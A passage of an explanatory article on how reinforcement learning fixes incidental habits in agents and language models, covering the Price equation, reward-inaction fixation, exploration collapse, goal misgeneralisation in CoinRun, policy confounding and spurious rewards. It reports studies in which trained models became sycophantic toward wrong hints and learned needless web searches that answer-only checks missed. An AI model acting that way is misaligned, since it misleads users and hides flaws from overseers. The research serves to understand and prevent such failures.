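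Reweighting can also make the reinforcement of incidental habits worse. One approach gives extra credit to tokens about which the model was uncertain, on the theory that these mark the important decisions. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) argues that uncertainty can also be high for stylistic words that barely affect whether the answer is correct. For example, a model may be uncertain whether to write "voilà" or "there we have it".

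*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) adds a separate reward for each token to the answer's advantage, so a token's total can have the opposite sign from that advantage. If a successful answer has an advantage of +1 and a useless token scores −1.5, the token's total is −0.5 and training makes it less likely. The token scores depend on a process reward model, a network that scores intermediate steps, and the paper recommends giving them less weight when the model is unreliable. If the model happens to score "voilà" highly, a word that was first reinforced by coincidence gains a systematic advantage.

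### Measuring the rule in training

Soubki and colleagues first checked their version of the Price equation on a learner small enough for exact calculation, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. Each action also had a trait that did not affect the reward, and the researchers could set how strongly it correlated with quality. When they trained the learner with GRPO, the trait rose if the correlation was positive and fell if it was negative, even though the reward function was the same in every setting.

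Soubki and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Except in the control runs, each training question came with an answer supposedly suggested by another person. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Each run lasted 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question. They repeated each condition with three random seeds.

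They tracked sycophancy, here a tendency to go along with a wrong hint. On 512 fixed questions, they measured how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint recommended it, compared with when the hint recommended a different wrong option. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in this test.

To estimate the covariance at each update, they sampled answers from the old policy and weighted each one by its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one. An answer whose probability rose from 0.020 to 0.022 would have a weight of 1.1. They then calculated how strongly these weights covaried with following the hint. The sum of the estimates over training closely matched the change in sycophancy that they measured from separate samples.

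The Price equation is true by definition for a trait of this kind, so the match should be close unless a few thousand sampled answers were too few for a good estimate. The experiment shows that the accounting is practical on a model of this size. It does not show that anyone could have predicted the result from the rewards alone, because the weights come from the policy after the update.

In the language-model experiment, following hints helped earn reward during training, because with four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing. Soubki and colleagues still count it as hitchhiking because the reward did not explicitly target agreement with the hint. The evidence that a trait can spread with no effect on reward at all comes instead from their small artificial learner.

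### Trait Selection Decomposition

The covariance measures the total pressure on a trait but doesn't identify its source. Suppose "voilà" gains 0.1 in log-odds at each update. The reward model may be scoring answers higher for containing the word, in which case replacing it would help. But the same growth could occur under a sound reward if the model being trained tends to write "voilà" after using a good method, and a new reward model would then make little difference.

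Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* on this problem in December 2026, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantitatively describes the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The aim is to find which pressure is making a misaligned trait spread, so that developers can deal with the cause.

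Discussion of how training changes a model's traits currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and Apollo hopes that measurements will give the two sides something to test. Apollo reports that it has verified the framework empirically on a range of models and reinforcement-learning pipelines. It also holds the broader view that studying these dynamics can reduce the risks of AI, which the outside co-authors do not necessarily share.

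### Where shared parameters break the rule

The exponential update treats a policy as a list in which each answer has its own entry. Rewarding one answer affects the others only because the probabilities must add up to 1. In a neural network, however, the parameters that produce one answer also help produce many others, including answers to questions that never appeared in training.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a rule for GRPO that includes this overlap. In simplified notation, the change in the probability $\pi_i$ of an answer $i$ is

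$$\Delta \pi_i \approx \eta\,\pi_i \sum_j \pi_j K_{ij} A_j + \text{noise}$$

where $A_j$ is the advantage of another answer $j$, possibly to a different prompt, and $K_{ij}$ measures how much learning from $j$ moves the probability of $i$. The noise comes from the choice of training prompts and from the sampling of answers.

The simple rule uses only an answer's own reward. With shared parameters, an answer can become more likely even if its own advantage is zero, because the model learned from a similar answer. Suppose a confident tone accompanies success on programming tasks, and $K$ is large between confident answers about code and confident answers about medicine. The model could then become more confident about medicine without any rewards on medical questions, so the covariance between tone and reward on those questions could not predict the change.

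The Price equation still holds in this situation because it uses each answer's growth as measured in the updated model, whatever caused that growth. For the same reason, it can only describe an update after it has happened.

Traits inside the network are harder to track. A researcher might measure a concept by the strength of a pattern of internal activity. After an update, the same text can produce different activity, so the transmission term is no longer zero. The model may also represent the concept differently after the update, so that the old measurement no longer captures it. Soubki and colleagues avoided both problems by training only the layers above the one they measured, which kept that layer's response to any given text fixed. Their test therefore does not cover training that changes every layer.

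## How a chance preference becomes fixed and outlasts its reward

The spinning robot learns by the linear reward-inaction rule, an old algorithm from control theory that mathematical psychologists developed independently. "Inaction" means that the policy stays the same when there is no reward. The rule is simple enough to show exactly how a preference with no basis in the reward can become permanent.

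### A tie that ends with one winner

Suppose a learner has two actions, A and B, and every choice earns a reward. Let $p$ be the probability of A and $a$ the step size. After A, $p$ becomes $p + a(1-p)$. After B, the probability of B rises in the same way, so $p$ falls to $(1-a)p$. The learner chooses A with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$, so the expected next value of $p$ is

$$p\,[\,p + a(1-p)\,] + (1-p)(1-a)\,p = p$$

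On average, training never favours either action. But a single run cannot stay in the middle. If $p'$ is the value after one step, a similar calculation gives

$$E[p'(1-p')] = (1-a^2)\,p(1-p)$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the learner is evenly split and 0 when it has settled on one action. With $a = 0.2$, the product shrinks by 4% per step on average, so every run tends toward choosing only one action. After 100 steps, the product averages only about 0.004.

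The average of $p$ across runs still equals its starting value, and every run ends at 0 or 1, so the share of runs that end at 1 must equal the starting $p$. An action that starts at 30% reaches 100% in 30% of runs. *Lost in Retraining* (2025) applies the same argument to models that learn from their own output. The argument also covers gene variants that spread through a population without affecting survival.

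A run can settle very early. With $p = 0.5$ and $a = 0.2$, the probability of B after $t$ straight choices of A is $0.5 \times 0.8^t$. The chance that the learner chooses A at every step, from the first onward, is therefore

$$\prod_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(1 - 0.5 \times 0.8^{t}\right) \approx 0.051$$

B has the same 5% chance of being chosen every time, so in about one run in ten the learner never tries one of its two actions. A learner that has chosen A ten times in a row has a 76% chance of never choosing B. Halving the step size to 0.1 cuts each action's 5% chance to about 0.3%. Fixation then takes longer, but the learner still becomes fixed on A in half the runs and on B in the other half.

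### When the worse action wins

Now suppose A earns a reward with probability $q_A$ and B with a lower probability $q_B$. The average change in $p$ favours A, but an early streak of rewarded Bs can still settle the matter. From an even start, B wins with a probability close to

$$\frac{1}{1 + (q_A/q_B)^{1/a}}$$

With $q_A = 0.55$ and $q_B = 0.45$, the rule settles on the worse action in about 27% of runs at a step size of 0.2, 12% at 0.1 and 1.8% at 0.05. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives the general result that the rule always ends on a single action, sometimes the wrong one, and that a small enough step makes this risk as small as one likes. Smaller steps also slow learning. When $q_A = q_B$, they don't change the odds, because the formula gives one half at any step size.

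### Policy gradients that commit too early

The exponential update, which multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, reliably finds the best action if it uses the true reward of every action. When the learner sees only the rewards of the actions it samples, the corresponding update is the natural policy gradient, which divides each observed reward by the probability of the action that earned it. This division compensates for rare actions being sampled less often, so the update is correct on average, but individual runs can still go badly wrong.

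Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed how a chance preference can become fixed, using two actions with constant rewards of 1 and 0. They subtracted a baseline of −1, which turned the rewards into 2 and 1, so even the worse action became more likely each time the learner chose it. In 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, the learner got stuck on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of trials, from the smallest step size to the largest. The paper also proves that with any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size, the learner has some chance of choosing the worse action forever. Changing the baseline does not change the average update, so the problem does not show up in an analysis of averages alone.

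A baseline between 0 and 1 solves this problem, because the worse action then gets a negative score and every choice moves the learner towards the better action. With three actions that pay 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues proved that the baseline with the least sampling noise can still lead the learner to the wrong action, because it can fall below 0.7 and so reinforce the second-best action. A noisier baseline between 0.7 and 1 reaches the best action with certainty, but choosing it requires knowing the two highest rewards in advance. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that a more practical baseline, the policy's own average reward, can also ensure convergence to the best action when rewards are fixed.

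The other remedy that Chung and colleagues prove is off-policy learning, in which the learner draws its actions from a separate policy that keeps trying everything and corrects its updates for the difference between the two policies. If rewards are bounded and one action is best, the learner converges on it as long as the smallest probability of trying any action falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. Making 10% of choices at random throughout would satisfy this. An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying varied, also keeps it from settling fully on any one action, including the best.

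Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, found a general test for this danger. If a learner keeps choosing the same action, and the combined probability of all other actions falls like $1/t^{\kappa}$ after $t$ repetitions, then $\kappa$ is the algorithm's *committal rate* for that action. When $\kappa = 1$, the probabilities fall like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity, so the learner will sooner or later try something else. Under linear reward-inaction, the chances of trying B during a streak of As fall geometrically and add up to only 2.5, so there is a real chance that the learner never tries B. Mei and colleagues proved that a method is guaranteed to find the best action only if its committal rate for every worse action is at most 1.

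The natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite committal rate and fails this test. The plain softmax policy gradient, which takes smaller steps as a probability nears 0 or 1, has a rate of exactly 1 and converges. The proofs cover a single situation with fixed, positive, noiseless rewards. Under these conditions, Mei and colleagues also showed that a method without outside information about which action is best can be guaranteed to find that action or can converge faster than $1/t$, but not both.

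They suggest accepting some risk, running several independent copies and keeping the best. If there are five copies and each has a 20% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is only about 0.03%. This works when failure lowers the reward, but it would not remove a harmless habit, because a copy with the habit can score as high as one without it.

Convergence can also take a very long time. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved that plain softmax policy gradient finds the best action at a small constant learning rate, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the proof to any constant rate. In the later paper's simulations with four actions, all ten runs converged rapidly at learning rates of 1 and 10. After a million steps, one run in ten was still stuck near a worse action at a rate of 100, and three in ten were at a rate of 1,000. The extended proof assumes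 that no two actions have the same average reward, so it does not cover a harmless habit that earns the same average reward as not having the habit.

### The hot stove effect

Bad luck can also fix a habit, by leading the learner to abandon the alternative. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. They proposed that it explains why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change, which others usually attribute to personality or culture.

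Suppose a robot's usual route through a building succeeds half the time, and a new route would succeed 60% of the time. The new route has a 40% chance of failing on the first try. If that failure makes the robot return to its usual route, it collects no more evidence about the new one and never discovers its mistake. If the first try succeeds and the robot keeps using the new route, its initial overestimate falls toward the true 60%. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, because the learner stops trying the options it underrates.

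Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that choose a disappointing option less often without abandoning it completely, which is closer to how a language model's policy behaves.

### Exploration collapse in language models

In verifiable-reward training, every correct answer to a problem earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor one correct solution over another. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove that a model that always gives the same correct solution is as optimal under this reward as one that uses every correct solution equally often. They then show why GRPO tends to produce models that repeat a single solution.

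Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by method A in 60% of its answers and by method B in 20%, and gets the other 20% wrong. In a group of eight answers, an average of 4.8 use A and 1.6 use B. Each correct answer in the group gets the same positive advantage, so A receives three times as much reinforcement as B and its lead grows. This is worse than linear reward-inaction, which leaves each method's average share unchanged when both earn equal rewards. The effect requires at least one wrong answer in the group, because the advantages are all zero when every answer earns the same reward.

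Lochab and colleagues tested this on a small artificial policy with three correct outputs. It collapsed onto whichever output was most probable at the start, or onto an arbitrary one when all three began with equal probabilities. When real language models collapse this way, a single attempt becomes more likely to succeed, but the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds can fall. Their remedy gives more of the reinforcement to rarer correct answers. On three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, it raised the success rate within 64 attempts on AIME24, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 percentage points, while accuracy on single attempts remained competitive.

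Chance alone rarely determines which behaviour a pretrained model settles on, because some behaviours start out more likely than others. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on known mixtures of data so they could trace where each style of answer came from. Reinforcement learning consistently pushed the models towards one dominant style that was already in the pretraining data. Models of different sizes settled on different styles, even with the same data. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a related bias, in which on-policy sampling over-reinforces the problems a model can solve early on, reducing the range of problems it can solve.

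Researchers commonly track the collapse by measuring entropy, which *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines as the average uncertainty of the model's next-token choices. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.06. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a search agent's entropy fell steadily from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which time the agent had stopped exploring.

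A small fall in entropy matters more in a long task. If an agent makes 50 decisions and takes its most likely option 95% of the time, it has about an 8% chance of taking that option every time. At 99%, the chance is about 61%. But low entropy is not always bad, because a model that has found a good method should use it. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, therefore identifies a collapse only when entropy keeps falling while the reward has stopped improving. It then returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

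However, entropy is an imperfect measure of habits. Lochab and colleagues note that a model can stay uncertain about individual tokens while its solutions collapse to a few. Presumably, a model can also vary its answers while repeating some of its wording. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes bonuses for rarely seen final answers, but a model could earn these and still open every answer with the same phrase.

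### Why correcting the reward may not be enough

Suppose the spinning robot has drifted to $p = 0.99$, as about half of such robots eventually would. Its developers now change the reward so that a room pays off 90% of the time without a spin and only 50% of the time with one. The robot enters the next room without spinning with probability 0.01. Each rewarded spin cuts that probability by a tenth, so it falls by 5% per room on average. The expected number of rooms it enters without spinning, before one of them has a chance to change the policy, is

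$$0.01 \times (1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots) = 0.2$$

The robot therefore has at most a one-in-five chance of ever trying the better action.

A milder version of this occurs in language models. If an answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a group of eight contains it only 0.8% of the time. Lochab and colleagues conclude that an answer with a probability far below one in $K$, where $K$ is the group size, cannot recover under on-policy learning. Their conclusion is reasonable for one solution to one problem, which training may revisit only a few times. A stylistic habit has more chances to reverse because it appears across many problems. Over 10,000 groups, the model would produce about 80 answers without the habit. If the corrected reward passes only those answers, each would typically get an advantage of about +2.65, as large as the one that can reinforce a rare tic.

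Often the correction does not penalise the habit. Skinner's pigeon eventually quit hopping when the food stopped, but a model that writes "voilà" in a correct answer still gets its reward for being correct. Removing the bonus that spread "voilà" does not create any pressure against it. If every answer in the group is correct, there is no update, and *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual graphs of loss and accuracy look stable while this happens.

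Even an explicit penalty can fail to remove a fixed habit. If all eight answers in a group contain "voilà", each loses the same amount, and subtracting the group's average reward cancels the penalty exactly. A trait that never varies has zero covariance with the reward, so training can act on the penalty only if some answers leave the word out.

### Early experience and the loss of plasticity

A learner can fail to change even when it has plenty of good evidence. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. They let it collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on only those points, and then resumed normal training. Almost a million further data points did not undo the damage. This setup was extreme, but the researchers found similar problems with much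 less intensive training.

In a second experiment, they trained an agent with nine updates per step instead of the usual one, and it performed poorly. They then gave its recorded experience to a freshly initialised copy, which learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore gathered adequate data, but its networks could no longer learn from it.

Nikishin and colleagues proposed periodically resetting some or all of the network while keeping the stored experience. This raised the score of the SPR algorithm from 0.380 to 0.478 on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, and that of the SAC algorithm from 501 to 656 on simulated control tasks. Both algorithms train repeatedly on stored experience, whereas GRPO mostly uses fresh rollouts, so the result does not carry over directly to language models.

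Supervised fine-tuning may be a closer parallel. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models with too much of it often improved little in later reinforcement learning. These models were overconfident about their next tokens and sensitive to small changes in their parameters, which made them harder to train. A procedure called Rejuvenation improved the later training on mathematics and agent tasks while preserving useful behaviour from the fine-tuning. Habits learned by imitation could therefore be difficult to remove with reward, although the study measured performance rather than the removal of habits.

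Nikishin's agents had overfitted to their early data. Networks can also lose *plasticity*, the ability to learn new things, simply through long training. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that networks trained by standard methods on one new task after another gradually got worse at learning, until they learned no better than a shallow network. They saw this in both image recognition and reinforcement learning.

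In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same decline in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not among the eight.

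The two smallest models started getting worse at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle. An 83-million-parameter model declined only after the seventh cycle, when it had been trained on 280 billion tokens. The decline started later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found signs of decline when they trained on all the languages together, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

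These models are tiny by current standards, and learning Vietnamese is a different task from unlearning a rewarded phrase. The largest model's ability to learn Vietnamese also improved by more than 1.5% before it declined. Loss of plasticity may be one reason habits persist in large language models, but there is more direct evidence that they persist because the model lacks alternatives or is under no pressure to change.

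## Habits that work only in the situations seen in training

A policy can learn the wrong rule even with plenty of data and a correct reward. This happens when two cues always agree in training, because a policy that follows either one earns the same reward. More rollouts in the same situations cannot separate the two cues. Such a habit differs from accidental reinforcement because its correlation with reward is systematic, and from reward misspecification because the reward is correct.

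### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin earns the only reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels. The layouts and obstacles varied, but the coin was always next to the right-hand wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places and tested the agents without further training. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The result was consistent across ten random seeds.

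Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. An agent that got stuck or ran into the first obstacle would be a capability failure instead. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, so the term applies even if nothing in the network represents a goal. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from reward hacking, because an agent that runs past the coin scores badly.

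Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, testing their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that chose at random between moving right, right and up, or right and down collected it in 55.50%, so most of the agent's coins seem to be ones it ran into on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also found the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind the agent.

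The original researchers used a different measure, the share of levels in which the agent missed the coin but reached the end. They compared it with the rate for a policy that couldn't see the coin. Even agents that never trained with a moved coin did slightly better than this baseline, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

The agents could have learned to run right or to run to the wall, since both rules work equally well in training. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, the agent kept going through it. Yet the agent's critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Adding a coin to the picture did not discernibly change those estimates. Training had therefore produced two different wrong rules in one system, "move right"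 in the policy and "be at the wall" in the critic.

### Why the easier cue wins

When several rules earn the same reward, the network tends to learn the easiest one. Langosco and colleagues expect the network to learn an unintended rule when that rule uses simpler features or earns reward more often than the intended one. Running right, for example, does not require the agent to recognise a coin.

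In another experiment from the same paper, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether shape or colour mattered, so this was a mistake only if the designers cared about shape.

These habits can form even when the cues agree only imperfectly in training. In a third game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

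*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) describes the same problem in a robot that picks up objects. If one background texture always appears with an object, the robot's policy may come to depend on the texture. This can happen even when the object's shape and position predict the right movement better, as long as the texture is easier to learn.

### Moving the coin during training

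Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in between 0% and 20% of the levels. Randomising just 2% greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and randomising more reduced it further. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), replicated the original failure and also trained agents with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level. Those agents then coped with coins anywhere in the level.

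It is surprising that 2% was enough. Suppose a policy always runs right, never dies, and picks up a randomly placed coin 55% of the time by accident. If 2% of levels have a random coin, it misses the coin in only

$$0.02 \times 0.45 = 0.009$$

or 0.9% of levels, and so still earns about 99% of the possible reward. With random coins in 0.02% of levels, it would lose less than one reward in 10,000, and training would have almost no reason to change it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a general version of this. When the situations that separate the two goals are rare enough, a policy that pursues the wrong one can be close to optimal on average reward.

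The paper proposes minimising the worst-case regret instead, where regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the policy receives. Regret is large on any level where the agent runs past the coin, however rarely that level occurs. With idealised training, this objective provably prevents goal misgeneralisation. Current training methods based on it do better than standard ones but still sometimes fail. The method also needs levels that distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the wall, and a generator that always puts the coin by the wall cannot produce any.

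Some habits are harder to remove than CoinRun's. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner. The agents did better as the region grew, but they still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

Armstrong and colleagues took another approach, using ACE, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. ACE compared the training levels with 50 unrewarded levels in which the coin had moved, and produced two candidate reward functions, roughly "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". A person would then pick the correct one. After further training on the chosen function, the agent collected 71.70% of the moved coins. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, collected 65.42%. The standard agent collected 59.13%, but the comparison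 is not quite fair, because only the ACE agents had experience of levels with moved coins. The experiment does show that little information was missing, since one choice by a person was enough to settle which rule was right.

### When the policy creates the correlation

In CoinRun, the level generator created the misleading correlation by putting the coin by the wall. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) showed in *Bad Habits* that a learner can also create one by settling into a routine. They call this *policy confounding*, and their main example is the Frozen T-Maze, a small simulated maze.

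The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start and must remember its colour to reach the matching goal at the far end. It can always see its own location. The reward is +1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step.

Early in training, the agent wanders and can reach any part of the maze after either signal, so its location is not a reliable guide to which goal will be rewarded. The penalty of 0.1 per step then pushes it towards the shortest routes. It learns to take the upper row to the green goal after a green signal, and the lower row to the purple goal after a purple one. Once it does this every time, it is in the upper row only when the signal was green. Its location now carries the same information as the signal, and the network can ignore the remembered colour without losing any reward. This works only because the two routes do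 not overlap. If they shared a corridor, the agent would still need its memory there.

The correlation holds only while the agent follows its learned policy, under which arriving at the green goal always earns +1. If an experimenter instead placed the agent there regardless of the signal, and the two colours were equally common, the average reward would be zero.

Suau and colleagues make this precise by asking what information a policy needs to keep, which they call its state representation. A representation suffices everywhere if it is enough to predict the next reward and the next situation from every possible state, after any action. In the T-Maze, the smallest such representation consists of the original signal and the current location. A representation suffices on the policy's own path if it is enough to make the same predictions for the states the policy visits and the actions it takes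 there. In the T-Maze, location alone is enough after the first step. In the extreme case, a policy of standing still needs no information, because nothing ever changes.

Suau and colleagues prove that a policy has confounded a representation if the representation works on the policy's path but leaves out something needed elsewhere. Such a representation can also include information irrelevant to the task. For example, if an agent always starts in the same place and makes the same moves, its position can be worked out from the elapsed time, so it could choose every action from the time alone.

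### The ice test

Suau and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice by training agents with PPO, a common on-policy algorithm. During training, they regularly tested the agents in a copy of the maze with ice in the middle, which made them slip from one row to the other. Averaged over ten runs, the agents' scores at first improved in both mazes. Once the agents committed to their routes, their scores on the ice fell, because those that slipped into the other row could no longer choose the correct goal.

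A further check supports the proposed explanation. The researchers changed only the remembered signal, from green to purple, and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. In the upper right corner, just before the goal, the swap had almost no effect in an untrained agent. It had a strong effect there after 10,000 training steps, but the effect had disappeared by 100,000 steps, so the agents had learned to use the signal and then stopped using it.

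Two other mazes produced the same pattern. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key near the start of a corridor and takes it to a door at the end. It cannot see whether it has the key, but during training it always has it by the time it gets near the door. When an episode starts near the door, the agent behaves as though it had the key. In Diversion, an obstacle forces the agent from the top row to the bottom one, which it never visits on its usual route. The agent can always see which row it is in but has learned to ignore this information, so policy confounding can occur even when nothing is hidden from the agent.

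The partial remedies all widen the range of the learner's training experience. DQN, an off-policy algorithm that trains on a store of past experience, performed optimally in both versions of all three mazes when the store was large. In the T-Maze, it did well on the ice when it stored its last 100,000 experiences but got worse when it stored only the last 10,000, because the smaller store soon held only experiences of the agent's routine. Making 10% of the agent's actions random solved the problem even with the small store.

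Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the T-Maze but not in Key2Door, probably because a few random moves rarely carry an agent to the far end of the corridor without the key. Adding more noise is not always an option, since too much changes which policy is best.

### Two sources of the same mistake

Both kinds of agent act on a cue that accompanies the right action but does not make it right, which researchers call causal confusion. In CoinRun, the training data never contained evidence against the wrong rule. Storing more experience would not help, because every stored level has its coin by the wall. In the T-Maze, the agent's early wandering supplied that evidence, but training discarded it as the policy narrowed. When exploration collapses, a learner can therefore lose not only its alternatives but also the information that made its own choices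 correct.

Causal confusion also occurs in learning by imitation. Suppose a driving program learns from recordings in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program may learn to brake when it sees the light, which is useless once it has to decide for itself when to brake. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up on policy confounding, treats such cases as a separate problem because the learner did not help create the correlation, which in this example came from the driver and the car.

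Retraining with a different seed would probably not reveal any of these habits, because the misleading correlation would be present in every run. A better test is to separate the cues, as the moved coin and the ice do.

### Language-model agents and robots

The earlier CoinRun and T-Maze results came from small networks in simple games. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar failure in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which it could run Python code. The reward depended only on the final answer. In some runs, every factual question came with an irrelevant cue, such as a label that looked like a reference to a web index.

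The trained model then received new mathematics problems with and without the label. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it searched the web in 40.1% of cases with the label and 0.9% without it, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. For a model trained without the label, the difference was only 1.4 points. The trained model's accuracy was almost the same with the label (83.0%) as without it (84.4%), so a developer who checked only the answers could easily have missed the habit. Unlike CoinRun's reward, this one did not penalise the habit even when the cues no longer appeared together, because a useless search did not lower the reward if the answer was still correct.

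Attaching programming cues to the mathematics problems did not produce a comparable habit of running Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues note that the model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its mathematics barely improved. They suggest that a model can learn to associate a cue only with a tool it has learned to use well. When they attached the programming cues to the factual questions, unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 points, so the fit between a cue's meaning and the tool also seems to matter.

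They then tested another cue, an instruction about answer format, and varied the share of its appearances that were with factual questions. At 100%, the cue raised searches on a harder set of mathematics problems by 21.7 points. At 80% or 90%, the increase was about 12 points, and at 70% and below it was roughly 2 points or less. This looks like a threshold, but its exact position is uncertain because each condition had only one training run.

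A penalty of 0.5 for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the habit without reducing accuracy. A call counted as unnecessary if a competent model could answer the question correctly without the tool. Because this test was general, nobody had to identify the misleading cue beforehand.

Large robot policies have similar problems. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Summarising earlier work, it reports that too little variety in the training data can make a model associate a task with a particular scene, camera position or trajectory. The written instruction then has little effect, because the scene determines what the robot does. More data helps only if it adds the relevant variation. A thousand more demonstrations of the same task in the same kitchen would not teach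 the robot to separate the task from the kitchen.

The misleading correlations in these larger systems came from the data, as in CoinRun. It is less clear whether large agents also create their own, as in the T-Maze. Suau and colleagues explicitly excluded realistic settings from their study. The conditions for this are present in language-model training, which mostly uses fresh rollouts from a policy that becomes less varied over time. For instance, a coding agent that always runs the tests before editing a file could learn to treat reaching the editing stage as a sign that the tests had passed. An experimenter could check for this by starting the agent at that stage with failing tests.

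## Random rewards and leftover reasoning in language models

A language model can also acquire a habit from a reward that carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with random rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. The model's score on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. The first version of the paper also reported gains of 13.8 points from rewarding only the format of an answer and 24.1 points from rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label.

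*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under the same treatment. It also reports that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

Shao and colleagues identified one behaviour that changed along with the score. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solution as a Python program, which it cannot run, and then states what the result would be. This behaviour, which they call code reasoning, appeared in 65% of answers before training and in more than 90% after training with spurious rewards, their term for rewards with little or no connection to correctness. In these models, code reasoning tends to accompany correct answers.

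### Why a coin toss should change nothing

A reward that ignores the answer has zero covariance with every trait, so the covariance rule predicts no average change in code reasoning. When a coin toss decides the reward, most of the rewarded answers contain code, but so do most of the unrewarded ones. The slides for *Spurious Rewards* (2025) explain that GRPO penalises the unrewarded answers because it subtracts the group's average reward, so most of the penalties also go to answers containing code.

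Chance can still change the outcome of a single run, as it did with the spinning robot, but drift alone would leave the average across many runs at 65%. If code reasoning reliably rises, something else in the training must be raising it.

### Clipping and tokens that are already likely

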